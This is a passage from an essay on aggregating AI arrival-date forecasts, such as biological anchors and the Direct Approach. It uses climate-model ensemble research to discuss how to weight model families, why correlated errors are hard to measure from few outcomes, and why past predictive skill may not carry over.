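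Turning a family tree of models into weights is harder with so few models. Biological anchors, the Full Takeoff Model, *GATE* and the Direct Approach gave central dates of 2050, 2043, 2034 and 2029. Their milestones are similar enough for a rough illustration, and the simple average is 2039. The first three share Cotra's training requirement. If they count as one family and the Direct Approach as another, weighting the two families equally gives about 2036. Grouping by organization instead, with the first two under Open Philanthropy and the last two under Epoch AI, gives 2039 again. Both groupings are reasonable. Kuma and colleagues grouped climate models by atmospheric code because other research had linked clouds to the spread in climate sensitivity. For AI forecasts, an analyst would first have to find out which shared inputs move the dates most.

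Error correlations are much harder to measure. Pennell and Reichler had 35 quantities, each measured at points all over the globe. Suppose two AI forecasting models had ten scored predictions each, and their errors had a correlation of 0.6. By the standard approximation, the 95% interval for the true correlation would run from about −0.05 to 0.89. Across that range, five such models could be as informative as five independent forecasts or only slightly more informative than one. Narrowing the interval to about 0.1 on either side would take around 160 outcomes, which would also have to be independent of one another. For one of their methods, Pennell and Reichler compared only places far enough apart that errors at one were largely unrelated to errors at another, but growth in AI revenue, benchmark scores and computation tends to speed up or slow down together.

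Forecasters can score intermediate predictions such as these before they can score predicted arrival dates, but the climate results suggest that a good score may not carry over to other predictions. Abramowitz and colleagues describe a test in which a set of models chosen for its accuracy on average past temperatures also did well on simulated future temperatures, while a set chosen for its accuracy on past warming trends did not keep its advantage. An AI forecasting model that correctly predicted the growth of computation through 2026 might likewise have no advantage in predicting when AI will be able to do all research.
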